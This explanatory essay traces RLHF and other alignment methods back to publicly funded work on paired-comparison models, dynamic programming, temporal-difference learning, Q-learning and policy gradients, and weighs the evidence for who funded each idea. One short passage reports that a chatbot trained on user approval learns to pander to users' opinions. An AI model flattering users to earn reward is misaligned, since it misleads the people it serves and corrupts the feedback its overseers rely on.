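# The publicly funded research behind AI alignment methods

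## What is claimed about the origins of alignment methods, and how such a claim is checked

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and the study of how to do so. The field is young, but several of its main methods grew out of older research on how to measure preferences, how machines learn from reward, how learned systems fail under attack, how to prove a program correct, and how to tell causes from correlations. Governments funded much of that research for other purposes. The claim under test is that such slow, publicly funded science supplied the techniques alignment now depends on.

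The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that pays for much of the country's basic research, makes a current version of this claim on an undated web page titled *Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. NSF traces the method from its grants for probability theory in the 1950s, through work on control theory and on a computer that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, to the textbook that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published in 1998. The page ends with a list of present-day uses, the first of which is chatbots refined from human feedback so that their responses are "aligned with human preferences". NSF shares the credit in one place, attributing dynamic programming, a method for breaking complex decisions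 into smaller steps, to researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank. The only milestone listed between the textbook and the chatbots is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The page names no paper that connects NSF grants to training on human feedback.

The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, has made the case more generally. Communications of the ACM's *Special Issue* (2025) is a series of articles on federal funding of academic research that ran in the society's magazine up to its December issue. Its editorial, *Keeping the Dream Alive* (Horvitz, Martonosi and colleagues, 2025), describes a "virtuous cycle" in which federal money pays for curiosity-driven research, which produces ideas and trained people; companies hire the people and build on the ideas; and the resulting products open markets and prompt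 new questions. The editors planned the issue to mark NSF's 75th anniversary, and after cuts at the agency they also meant it to persuade policymakers and the public. They call it "a collection of personal narratives". The articles are strong evidence of who funded the work they describe, since scientists know who paid for their own research, but weak evidence that public funding pays off, because the contributors are people whose research succeeded. The editorial also covers computing as a whole, from databases to medical imaging, and does not mention alignment.

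### Alignment and the training of a language model

Definitions of alignment differ in scope. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, defines it as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and does not specify whether the humans are developers, users or society at large. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, observe that many definitions also refer to the system's own goals and values. Since scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, most research in practice aims only at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Under this narrower definition, the history of alignment methods includes any older technique for scoring, testing or proving things about behaviour.

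Most of these alignment methods now apply to language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numbers (weights) arranged in layers. It takes in text and computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Developers build one in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal about language and the world but only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

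Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers can train it further on chosen examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and they can use reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Nobody knows how to write such a check for qualities like tact or helpfulness, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for these. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes RLHF as a two-step procedure. First, crowd workers compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer, and the developers train a separate network, the reward model, on those choices until it can rate any piece of text. Second, the developers train the language model to produce text that the reward model rates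 highly. In this step the language model is called the policy, meaning the rule that picks the next word.

The policy learns to earn a high score, which is only a stand-in for what people want. Casper and Mindermann give the example of a chatbot that learns to pander to each user's opinions when developers train it to say things users approve of.

RLHF's basic ingredients were still in use in 2026. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a document on testing and safety that accompanies a release, Anthropic reports that it pretrained the model and then post-trained it towards the values in "Claude's constitution", its written account of how it wants Claude to behave. Workers it engages through outside data platforms select preferred outputs, evaluate safety and try to make the model fail.

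Casper and Mindermann sort technical work on trustworthy systems into three categories from safety engineering: specification, design and verification. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Preference measurement helps supply one when nobody can write the rules down, and reinforcement learning helps build a system that follows it. Design also includes adversarial training, in which developers construct inputs that make a model fail and then train the model to handle them. Verification includes formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Interpretability researchers use causal inference when they set an internal quantity to a chosen value and see what changes in the output. Other safety methods, such as filtering the training data or monitoring a model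 after release, are not part of these five lines of research.

### Four grades of descent

Saying that an alignment method "comes from" an older idea can mean several things. In their timeline of RLHF, Lambert and colleagues distinguish direct links, which show the continuous development of a specific technology, from arrows, which show motivation and conceptual connections. A four-grade scale allows closer comparison.

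The strongest grade is reuse of the same formula. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of choices between two items. In today's notation each item has a score *s*, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Developers commonly use this same formula to train a reward model, so that the scores it assigns to two answers predict which one the worker picked. Anyone can confirm the descent by comparing the two equations, regardless of what either group of researchers remembered or cited.

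The tie is slightly looser when an algorithm's inventors name its predecessor. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan did so in their 1992 paper on Q-learning, a method that learns how useful each action is in each situation. They wrote that it learns similarly to Sutton's 1988 temporal-difference method, which improves a prediction by comparing it with what happens next. A citation alone is a weaker tie, because authors cite many works from which they took nothing. They have to identify in the later paper what they took or adapted.

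Public money can also reach a project through a tool or a trained person. One such tool is the LLVM compiler infrastructure, software that helps turn programmers' code into instructions a machine can run. Vikram Adve, writing in Communications of the ACM, credits federal funding, mainly from NSF, for LLVM's existence and reports that AI developers increasingly use it. In the same issue, Kathleen McKeown suggests that the students who trained on NSF grants in language processing are perhaps the agency's most important legacy. These contributions are real but spread widely. Nearly all iPhone software also relies on LLVM, for example, so finding it in an alignment project is little evidence of where the project's ideas came from.

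The weakest grade is resemblance. Inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behavior, is closely related to training a reward model, since both recover a reward function from evidence about what someone wants. Yet Lambert and colleagues found little mention of it in the literature on RLHF, which they attribute to the engineering path by which a stable version of RLHF emerged. That evidence alone shows only a resemblance, though the link would earn a higher grade if an author stated that RLHF drew on inverse reinforcement learning. The similarity that NSF reports between reward-learning algorithms and the brain's dopamine neurons is also only a resemblance as far as the algorithms' origin is concerned, because researchers noticed it in the 1990s, when the algorithms already existed.

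### Evidence of funding and of borrowing

The best evidence of who paid for research is an acknowledgement in the paper or a statement by its author, such as Barto's account in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* of his Air Force and NSF grants. A funder's list of successes is weaker evidence. When Barto and Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, NSF listed the programmes that had supported Barto and credited them with driving today's advances in machine learning. The first programme listed, the National Robotics Initiative, began in 2011, more than a decade after Barto and Sutton's textbook. The list establishes that NSF funded Barto, but not which grant paid for which idea.

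The evidence for borrowing is a statement in the later paper of what was taken from earlier work. Without one, the borrowing remains unconfirmed. Funding remains unconfirmed if there is neither an acknowledgement nor an author's statement. The chapters below mark these gaps.

Databases can record a paper's funders incorrectly, so it is safer to check the paper itself. Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016), in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, read the acknowledgements of 7,510 British cancer papers from 2011 and compared them with the records in two large databases. The Web of Science identified about 93% of the papers with funding information but failed to list the funders correctly in about 32% of cases. For MEDLINE/PubMed, the figure was about 75%.

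A missing acknowledgement is harder to interpret, because authors often leave out their funding. Grassano and colleagues also collected earlier studies of papers with a known funder. Authors reported funding in 72.9% of 584 papers from a European Union programme, 75.2% of 2,962 papers from Australia's medical research council, and only 52.9% of 221 papers from Dutch climate programmes. Reporting habits also differ by field and period. In *Psychological Review*, where Louis Thurstone published his law of comparative judgement in 1927, authors reported funding in 70.3% of a sample of papers from 1971 to 1990, but in 31.9% of a sample that reached back to 1900. Grants were probably scarcer in the earlier decades, so custom may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the lack of an acknowledgement in a 1920s paper is poor evidence that its author had no support.

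Authors also tend to name outside funders and omit their own institution, a limitation that *Research Funding in the Middle East and North Africa* (2023) raises for this kind of data. Acknowledgements can therefore leave out a professor's salary at a state university, which is public money, as well as the wages and computers that a company provides to its own researchers. Because both public and private support can be understated, it would be unwise to compute a public share of the credit by counting acknowledgements.

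Even a complete acknowledgement shows only that a project received money. Whether the grant was necessary depends on what would have happened without it. Funders try to choose people and projects likely to succeed, and some of those would have succeeded on other money. Studies that try to correct for this find small effects. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), a study of Swiss grants, reviews several of them. In one, a public grant to engineering professors in Germany was associated with about one additional publication over a fixed period. Another found no significant effect of NSF funding for researchers 5 to 15 years past their doctorate, after accounting for the evaluation of their projects. These are averages over ordinary output, and counting papers cannot show whether one unusual idea would have appeared anyway, in another laboratory or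 ten years later. The findings are a good reason not to infer from an acknowledgement that a grant was necessary, but they do not show that any particular grant was unnecessary.

### Measuring the lag

Because the claim is about slow science, checking it also requires measuring the lag, which is the number of years between an idea's first publication and its first use in an alignment method. The lag starts at publication because it is often impossible to establish when someone had an idea or first received money to work on it. It ends with the first use in a method, even if no product follows for years.

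The lag between the Bradley–Terry formula's publication in 1952 and its use in alignment depends on the endpoint chosen. Paul Christiano and colleagues used the formula in 2017 to train agents in simulated control tasks and games from human comparisons. If that counts as the first alignment use, the lag is 65 years. Measured to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it is 70. Barto, by contrast, measures the long "incubation" period of reinforcement learning to its widespread acceptance, which he illustrates with citations to his work that stayed low at first and then climbed.

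Statisticians used the Bradley–Terry formula in taste tests and sports rankings long before anyone trained a reward model. A long lag therefore need not mean that an idea went unused or that its funders had to wait for a return. Part of the 65-year lag exists because alignment research is a recent field.

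## 1927 to 1959: Measuring preferences by asking people to compare two things

The Bradley–Terry formula, which developers now use to train reward models, came out of research on food. In the early 1950s, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry were working on statistical methods for taste panels, groups of people who sample food to help researchers find out whether a new recipe, package or insecticide has changed it. In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, Bradley (1953) explained to food scientists why panels might do better to compare samples than to score them.

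Scores are hard to combine because tasters use a scale differently. One may use the whole range while another stays within a narrow band, and two tasters with equally wide bands may have different averages. Reference samples with agreed scores help to fix the scale, but panels often used only one. Adding more means more tasting, and tasters tire quickly. Bradley quotes two food researchers, Harrison and Elder, who called the numerical scale a "rubber yardstick". They had repeatedly seen a wide gap in score between two samples shrink when tasters received a third, better sample along with them. Bradley also argued that where the differences are very small, a score can look more precise than the judgement behind it.

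Comparing two samples demands less of a taster than rating them on a scale, because the taster only has to pick one and has no scale to remember. A single answer does not show how much better the chosen sample was, but statistical models can estimate the size of the difference from how consistently people choose the same item. The number of judgements needed to compare every pair also grows quickly with the number of items, and *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* points out that 20 items require 190.

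### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, had published such a model in 1927. In his autobiography, *L. L. Thurstone*, he traced it to his teaching. Students of psychophysics, the measurement of sensation, traditionally judged which of two weights was heavier. Thurstone thought this trivial, so he gave his students pairs of crimes and asked which was more serious. No instrument measures seriousness, so he needed a theory that could produce a scale from the answers alone.

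Thurstone illustrated the principle in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. If 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and 55% call B worse than C, it is reasonable to say that A and B are further apart on a scale of seriousness than B and C are.

To turn the percentages into distances, Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time a person considers it. The impressions scatter around a typical value *S* in a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation σ. In a comparison, the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. The law is

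S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two impressions, and x₁₂ is the share of judgements in favour of item 1, converted to standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, *r* is zero and every item has the same σ, which serves as the unit. The law then reduces to S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂. In the crime example, A and B are 1.81 units apart and B and C only 0.18.

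Thurstone considered the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct". He defined its spacing so that impressions would follow the normal curve, then checked whether one set of positions on the scale could reproduce all the answers. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he showed 239 undergraduates 210 pairs of nationalities and asked which of each pair they would rather associate with. The percentages he calculated from the 21 scale positions differed from the actual ones by 3 points on average. When the same pair appeared twice, the two results differed by about 2 points, so part of the error was noise. Thurstone had derived the positions from the same answers, but a close fit was not guaranteed, because 21 numbers had to reproduce 210 percentages.

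The largest misfit, averaging 6 points, was for Jews. About 15% of the students were Jewish and prejudice was common among the others, so Thurstone suspected that attitudes might form two peaks instead of one. A single position per item describes such a divided group poorly. Food raised the same difficulty, and Thurstone wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that one could hardly expect liking for artichokes or oysters to follow a normal curve.

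### The Bradley–Terry model

Bradley and Terry's model of 1952 gives each item *i* a positive rating πᵢ, where π is only a label and has nothing to do with circles. The probability that a person picks *i* over *j* is

P(i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, described this formula as a heuristic extension of the case with only two items, in which the ratings are the two probabilities of being chosen. Only the ratio of the ratings matters, so doubling them all leaves the probabilities unchanged. If each item's score *s* is the natural logarithm of its rating, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by πᵢ gives the logistic formula that developers use today, which depends only on the gap sᵢ − sⱼ. Adding the same number to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged too. This means the scores can rank items without showing whether any of them is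 good, a limitation that reward models share.

Statisticians find the ratings by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. Suppose tasters pick A over B in 6 of 8 tastings. If *p* is the probability of picking A, a particular sequence of six As and two Bs has probability p⁶(1 − p)². This is 0.0039 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.0053 when *p* is 0.9, and it peaks at 0.0111 when *p* is 6/8, or 75%. A's rating is therefore three times B's, because 3/(3 + 1) is 75%, and the gap between their scores is ln 3, about 1.10. If the tasters had picked A all eight times, there would be no best finite gap, because a larger one would always fit slightly better.

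With more items, the calculation proceeds in rounds, starting from equal ratings. In each round, the statistician computes a new rating for each item by dividing its total number of wins by the sum, over all its opponents, of n/(πᵢ + πⱼ), where *n* is the number of comparisons between the two items and πᵢ and πⱼ are their current ratings. The statistician then rescales the new ratings to add up to 1. The ratings stop changing once each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Bradley applied the procedure to 372 comparisons of four versions of a product. The ratings started at 0.25 each and settled at 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Nobody had compared the third version with the fourth, but the ratings imply that 62% of tasters would pick the third. Researchers can therefore skip many of the pairs, as long as chains of comparisons link all the items.

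Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model are closely related, as Bradley demonstrated in 1953 with the help of a suggestion from the statistician R. A. Fisher. He kept Thurstone's picture of two fluctuating impressions but replaced the normal curve with a squared hyperbolic secant, another bell-shaped curve. The probability of picking *i* is then an area under the new curve:

P(i over j) = ∫ ¼ sech²(y/2) dy, from y = −(sᵢ − sⱼ) to infinity

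This integral equals πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). In practice, the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's give similar probabilities. If both assign 75% to a certain gap, the Bradley–Terry model gives 90% for a gap twice as large and Thurstone's gives 91%. For a gap three times as large, they give 96% and 98%.

Bradley cited Thurstone and knew that psychologists had long used paired comparisons, so the practice of asking people to compare has a documented path from psychology to food science. However, neither model's formula was derived from the other's. Bradley described the mathematical formulations as "apparently different" and presented the link as an observation about two existing models.

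### When preferences run in a circle

If tasters also compare B with a third sample, C, and pick B in 6 of 8 tastings, the ratings of A, B and C are in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1. The odds of picking A over C are the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C, or 9 to 1, so the model predicts that 90% of tasters would pick A over C. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that assuming this multiplication rule for every set of three items leads to the Bradley–Terry formula.

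Now suppose that the tasters do compare A with C, and pick C in 6 of 8 tastings. They prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which statisticians call a circular triad. Each item has won 8 of its 16 comparisons. Since the fitted ratings have to match the win totals, all three ratings are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair, although the tasters split 75% to 25% on each. The score gap between A and B has fallen from 1.10 to zero, even though the tasters' choices between A and B haven't changed.

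The ratings do not show the direction of the circle. If all three majorities had gone the other way, each item would still have won 8 comparisons and the fit would be identical. Hamilton and colleagues note that the same is true of individual results, since reversing one win of A over B, one of B over C and one of C over A leaves every total unchanged.

A circle does not prove that people are inconsistent. If three samples are equally good and a taster compares each pair once, chance alone produces a circle a quarter of the time. A circle that repeatedly runs in the same direction is better evidence, because under the model both directions are equally likely. The lopsided result above is still weak evidence, because among experiments in which each item wins 8 times, the model would produce a circle at least that lopsided about 6% of the time. The same percentages from 80 tastings per pair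 would be decisive.

Real surveys contain milder conflicts of this kind. In Thurstone's study of crimes, 56% of the students who compared homicide directly with rape considered homicide worse, but the scale he calculated from all 171 pairs ranked rape as worse. He acknowledged that this might be noise. Bradley reported in 1982 that the model usually fitted data from food and consumer tests well. Where it failed, one or more items often had a characteristic the others lacked, which may have led people to judge by a different quality when comparing those items.

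Pooling several people's answers can hide disagreement between them. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper included a small taste test in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge picked the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second picked them 7, 5 and 3 times. The combined totals of 8, 12 and 10 suggest that diet made little difference, but the judges disagreed about it. Bradley and Terry's method included a test for such disagreement, which requires keeping each judge's answers separate.

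### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula from an assumption about choices among any number of options. Let P_T(i) be the probability of choosing *i* from a full set T, and P_S(i) the probability of choosing it from a smaller set S within T. Luce's choice axiom is

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (the sum of P_T(k) over every option k in S)

So removing options raises the probabilities of the rest but keeps their ratios the same. If samples A, B and C have ratings of 9, 3 and 1, people offered all three would pick A 69% of the time, B 23% and C 8%. If C ran out, they would still pick A three times as often as B, so A would get 75% of choices and B 25%. When S contains just two options, the axiom gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

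The axiom assumes that the choice between two options does not depend on what else is available. This fails most clearly when options are similar. Suppose people choose orange juice and cola equally often, and a shop adds a second, almost identical orange juice with the same rating as the first. The axiom predicts that each drink will get a third of the choices, so cola drops from 50% to 33%. But cola drinkers would probably keep buying cola, and the two juices would split the rest. Harrison and Elder's tasters gave scores rather than making choices, but the third sample affected the gap between the first two, which is the kind of influence the axiom rules out.

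Luce himself saw limits to his axiom. According to Hamilton and colleagues, he argued that people often choose in stages, first narrowing the options and then picking from those left. In a simple decision these stages should not affect the result, but in a complex one he expected the intermediate groupings to affect it. The Bradley–Terry formula can also hold for pairs even when the axiom fails for larger sets, since pairwise data do not show how people choose among three or more options.

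### Zermelo's chess ratings

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the formula to rate chess players more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry published it. His paper, *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (Zermelo, 1929), also used maximum likelihood to find the ratings. The first half of the paper establishes that the likelihood has a maximum, by dividing the players into suitable groups, and the second half works out the ratings numerically, according to *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)* (Glickman, 2013). Zermelo counted a draw as half a win, as *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* explains.

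Hamilton and colleagues describe Bradley and Terry's work as an independent rediscovery. In 1982, Bradley acknowledged that Zermelo had proposed the model first, and added that L. R. Ford had proposed it independently in 1957. The model's first use in alignment, in 2017, came 88 years after Zermelo's work and 65 years after Bradley and Terry's.

### Who paid for the work

Bradley prepared his 1953 paper under a Research and Marketing Act contract with the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, part of the US Department of Agriculture. He worked at the Virginia Agricultural Experiment Station. In 1951 and 1952 he and Terry sent the Bureau reports on statistical methods for sensory testing, so the same contract probably supported their 1952 paper, although this is unconfirmed. In his 1982 chapter Bradley credited the Office of Naval Research with sponsoring much of his later work on paired comparisons.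 His consulting for General Foods on product evaluation also stimulated much of his research.

The agricultural contract is good evidence that public money reached this line of work, but the money was for a practical problem in food testing, which fits poorly with the computing society's editorial and its picture of curiosity-driven science. Three independent derivations in 28 years also suggest that someone would have found the formula without the contract. The contract's more distinctive product may have been the practical tools that Bradley and Terry supplied, including significance tests and tables that spared food researchers the calculations. Zermelo's paper had not led to a comparable body of work. Hamilton and colleagues found little development of paired comparisons between the late 1920s and the 1950s.

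Thurstone's known support was at least partly private. He began the nationality study under the Illinois Institute for Juvenile Research, whose funding is unconfirmed, and completed it under the Local Community Research Committee at the University of Chicago, a private university. The Committee also employed the research assistant who did all the calculations. According to SNAC's *University of Chicago. Social Science Research Committee*, the Committee started in 1923 with $21,000 from the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial, a private foundation, and had received further grants of nearly half a million dollars by 1931. The Rockefeller Archive Center puts the foundation's total support for the university at $3.4 million. It is unconfirmed whether any of this money supported the 1927 paper on the law itself. The funding of Luce's work on the choice axiom is also unconfirmed.

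## 1953 to 1999: The theory of learning from reward

The Bradley–Terry model turns people's choices into scores. To change a system so that its outputs score higher, RLHF uses reinforcement learning, whose mathematics grew out of work on planning a series of decisions. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, called this subject dynamic programming. In *An Introduction to the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1953), he studied processes that unfold in stages, where the outcome of earlier steps can guide later ones.

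### States, rewards and the Bellman equation

A year later, Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, described the condition of a system at any moment by a set of numbers, its state, which changes as someone makes decisions. In 1957 he introduced the version that reinforcement learning uses, the Markov decision process, as *History of Reinforcement learning (IRL part-2)* (2020) recounts. It has four parts:

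- a set of states, such as the possible positions in a board game
- a set of actions
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
- the expected reward R(s, a) for taking action *a* in state *s*

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened before.

The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Because a process may never end, the total could be infinite, so researchers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it comes one step later and as 8.1 when it comes two steps later. The value V(s) of a state is the discounted total that the best possible choices would earn from there on average. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

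V(s) = max over *a* of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states *s′*. The equation reduces a long plan to a single choice, because the values of the next states already account for everything that could follow. Suppose a player can stop and collect 10, or continue for no immediate reward to a state worth 12. Continuing is worth 0.9 × 12, or 10.8, so the player should continue. If there is also a 10% chance that continuing ends the game with nothing, continuing is worth only 0.9 × 0.9 × 12, or 9.72, and the player should stop.

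A computer can solve the equation by guessing a value for every state and then applying the formula repeatedly until the values settle. But this requires knowing all the transition probabilities and rewards in advance, and the work grows with the number of states. Each extra variable multiplies that number, a difficulty Bellman called the "curse of dimensionality".

The US Air Force probably funded Bellman's 1953 RAND report, although the specific contract is unconfirmed. The Air Force had established RAND shortly after the Second World War, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing. A later RAND report, *Dynamic programming and the calculus of variations* (Dreyfus, 1965), names an Air Force contract, and RAND counts dynamic programming among the legacies of its Air Force work.

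### Samuel's checkers program

An important early program that learned from reward came from a company, IBM. Arthur Samuel published his work on the program, which played checkers against itself, in 1959. It scored each board position by adding up the position's features, each with an adjustable weight. To choose a move, it looked several moves ahead and found the score it could expect to reach if both sides played well. The program then adjusted its weights to bring the current position's score closer to that later score.

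Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, identified Samuel's procedure as the earliest known use of temporal-difference learning. He also noted that it made successive scores agree with one another but never compared the last score with the result of the game, so a useless formula that gave every position the same score would have satisfied it. Samuel did see the program get worse during long sessions of self-play, and he could get it improving again by resetting its largest weight to zero.

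Even so, Samuel's program came to rival checkers masters. IBM's interest in AI did not last. The National Research Council reports that the company continued to work on checkers and chess, but that an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for the field. A private laboratory had produced one of the central ideas of reinforcement learning, but almost thirty years passed before Sutton gave it a general theory.

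### Klopf's theory and the Air Force project

Other researchers had tried learning from reward and dropped it. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a network that learned this way in 1954, then turned to pattern recognition in their next paper (Barto 2019, *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges*). Barto thinks that many researchers believed they were studying trial and error when they were studying error correction. Correcting an error requires knowing the right answer, while a reward only rates what the system did. Barto compares it to a film critic, who can judge a film without knowing how to make a better one. This later made rewards useful for alignment, because people can often recognise a helpful answer that they couldn't write themselves.

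Harry Klopf, a senior scientist at an Air Force laboratory in Ohio, revived the subject with a theory about the brain. He argued that the main goal of living things is to maximise something like pleasure. Most scientists thought that living things seek equilibrium, keeping quantities such as body temperature within narrow limits, but Klopf considered this only a subgoal. He thought that even single neurons change their connections to get more of a local equivalent of pleasure and less of one of pain.

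In 1977 the Air Force Office of Scientific Research began funding a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to assess whether Klopf's theory had merit. Three professors led it and hired Barto, who had just finished his doctorate. Sutton, a new graduate student with a degree in psychology, joined him soon afterwards. As Barto recalls in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, the only deliverables were annual reports and a final report. He had almost no teaching or committee work and no pressure to publish, and the professors gave the two newcomers nearly complete freedom. Barto and Sutton rejected parts of the theory but kept the idea of a system that maximises the sum of its rewards over time.

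NSF's *Turing Awardees* dates Barto's first award from the agency to 1984, seven years after the Air Force project began. It lists no award for Sutton, although Barto recalls that NSF grants helped support his graduate students. The NSF division that supported Barto also asked only for reports. Citations to the group's work stayed low for years, and public funding was unsteady. In Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners*, Barto remembers "periods of time when I could not get funding" because his subject was out of fashion.

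Barto and Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award for developing the foundations of reinforcement learning. Their early project was much closer to curiosity-driven science than Bradley's contract on food testing was. Klopf's position in the Air Force may partly explain why a military agency paid to examine a theory so far from the mainstream. If so, the funding depended partly on a sympathetic insider, and a funder cannot easily reproduce that by writing looser contracts.

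### Temporal-difference learning

Sutton's main contribution from this period was temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a state from experience. After moving from state *s* to state *s′* and receiving a reward *r*, the learner computes an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the learner's current estimate. The first two terms are a new estimate of what state *s* was worth, based on one more step of experience, so δ is positive when things turned out better than expected. The learner then adds αδ to V(s), where α is a small number that sets how fast it learns.

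Sutton illustrated the method with a weather forecaster who on Monday gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday raises it to 75%. No reward arrives between the two forecasts, and there is no discount, so δ is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. If α is 0.1, the forecast for days like Monday rises from 50% to 52.5%. A conventional method would wait until Saturday, then raise the forecast to 55% if it rained or lower it to 45% if it did not.

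Learning from a guess can work better than learning from the true outcome, as Sutton illustrated with a game. A player reaches an unfamiliar position that leads to a familiar one, from which the player has lost 90% of the time, but this time the player happens to win. Suppose the unfamiliar position's estimated chance of winning starts at 50% and α is again 0.1. A method that learns only from outcomes raises the estimate to 55%. Temporal-difference learning instead compares the position with the 10% chance of winning from the next one, and lowers the estimate to 46%. A lucky result does less damage because the method uses all the earlier games that passed through the familiar position. Sutton also proved that temporal-difference learning reaches the correct predictions in certain special cases.

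The group had already applied the idea to a control problem. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) had a simulated system balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart from side to side. The system had no information about which push was correct. It received a signal only when the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of its track. By then it had made many pushes, and the signal did not indicate which of them had caused the failure.

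Barto and colleagues divided the work between two components, later known as the actor and the critic. The actor chose the pushes, and the critic learned to predict failure by the temporal-difference method. The actor became more likely to repeat a push in similar situations if the critic's prediction of failure fell afterward, and less likely if it rose. The critic thus turned a rare signal of failure into feedback at every step.

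The Air Force was probably the main sponsor of the pole-balancing paper, although the paper's own acknowledgement is unconfirmed. The paper appeared a year before Barto's first NSF award, and Barto places it at the end of the exploratory period that the Air Force funded. Sutton wrote his 1988 paper while employed at GTE Laboratories, part of a telephone company, and acknowledged an Air Force contract for the early stages of the research.

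### From control theory to learning without a model

The Massachusetts group had started from psychology and only later studied how its methods related to Bellman's. Barto writes that they wanted to "speak the language" of mathematicians and engineers to attract them to the subject. In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (1991), Sutton, Barto and Williams presented reinforcement learning as a way to solve Markov decision processes without knowing or estimating their transition probabilities. Their example was a walking robot. An engineer may be unable to specify how each limb should move, but can still give the robot the goals of going forward, staying upright and not damaging itself.

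Sutton and his co-authors concentrated on Q-learning, which Watkins had introduced in his 1989 thesis at Cambridge. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step, the learner moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward it received plus the discount factor γ times the highest Q in the next state. Watkins proved that the estimates become correct if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its adjustments at a suitable rate. His proof applies to a table with a separate entry for each combination of state and action. For large problems, Sutton and his co-authors suggested replacing the table with a neural network or another compact formula, but nobody yet knew whether the guarantee would still hold.

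The paper acknowledges NSF grants to Barto and Williams and an Air Force grant to Barto. Sutton was still at GTE.

### The policy gradient

Q-learning chooses whichever action has the highest estimated value, so a tiny change in one estimate can make it choose a different action. Researchers had found simple problems on which such methods never settled on a policy when they used compact formulas to estimate values. An alternative is to adjust the policy itself. A network with adjustable parameters θ gives each action a probability π(a), and training changes θ in the direction that most quickly increases the expected reward. That direction is the gradient, written ∇.

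For a single decision, the expected reward J is the sum of π(a)r(a) over all actions. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

The learner cannot compute this sum, because it sees a reward only for the action it takes. But calculus gives ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇ln π(a), where ln is the natural logarithm. Substituting this,

∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ln π(a)

This is the average of r(a)∇ln π(a) over actions the policy chooses, so the learner can estimate the gradient by taking one action and multiplying its reward by ∇ln π(a). A single estimate may be far off, but it is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the gradient.

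Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named algorithms of this form REINFORCE. The learner doesn't need a model of the reward's source, which could be a game, a person or another network. Williams also showed how to combine the estimate with backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how each weight in a network affects its output. The combination works even if only the final output is random, as it is when a language model picks its words.

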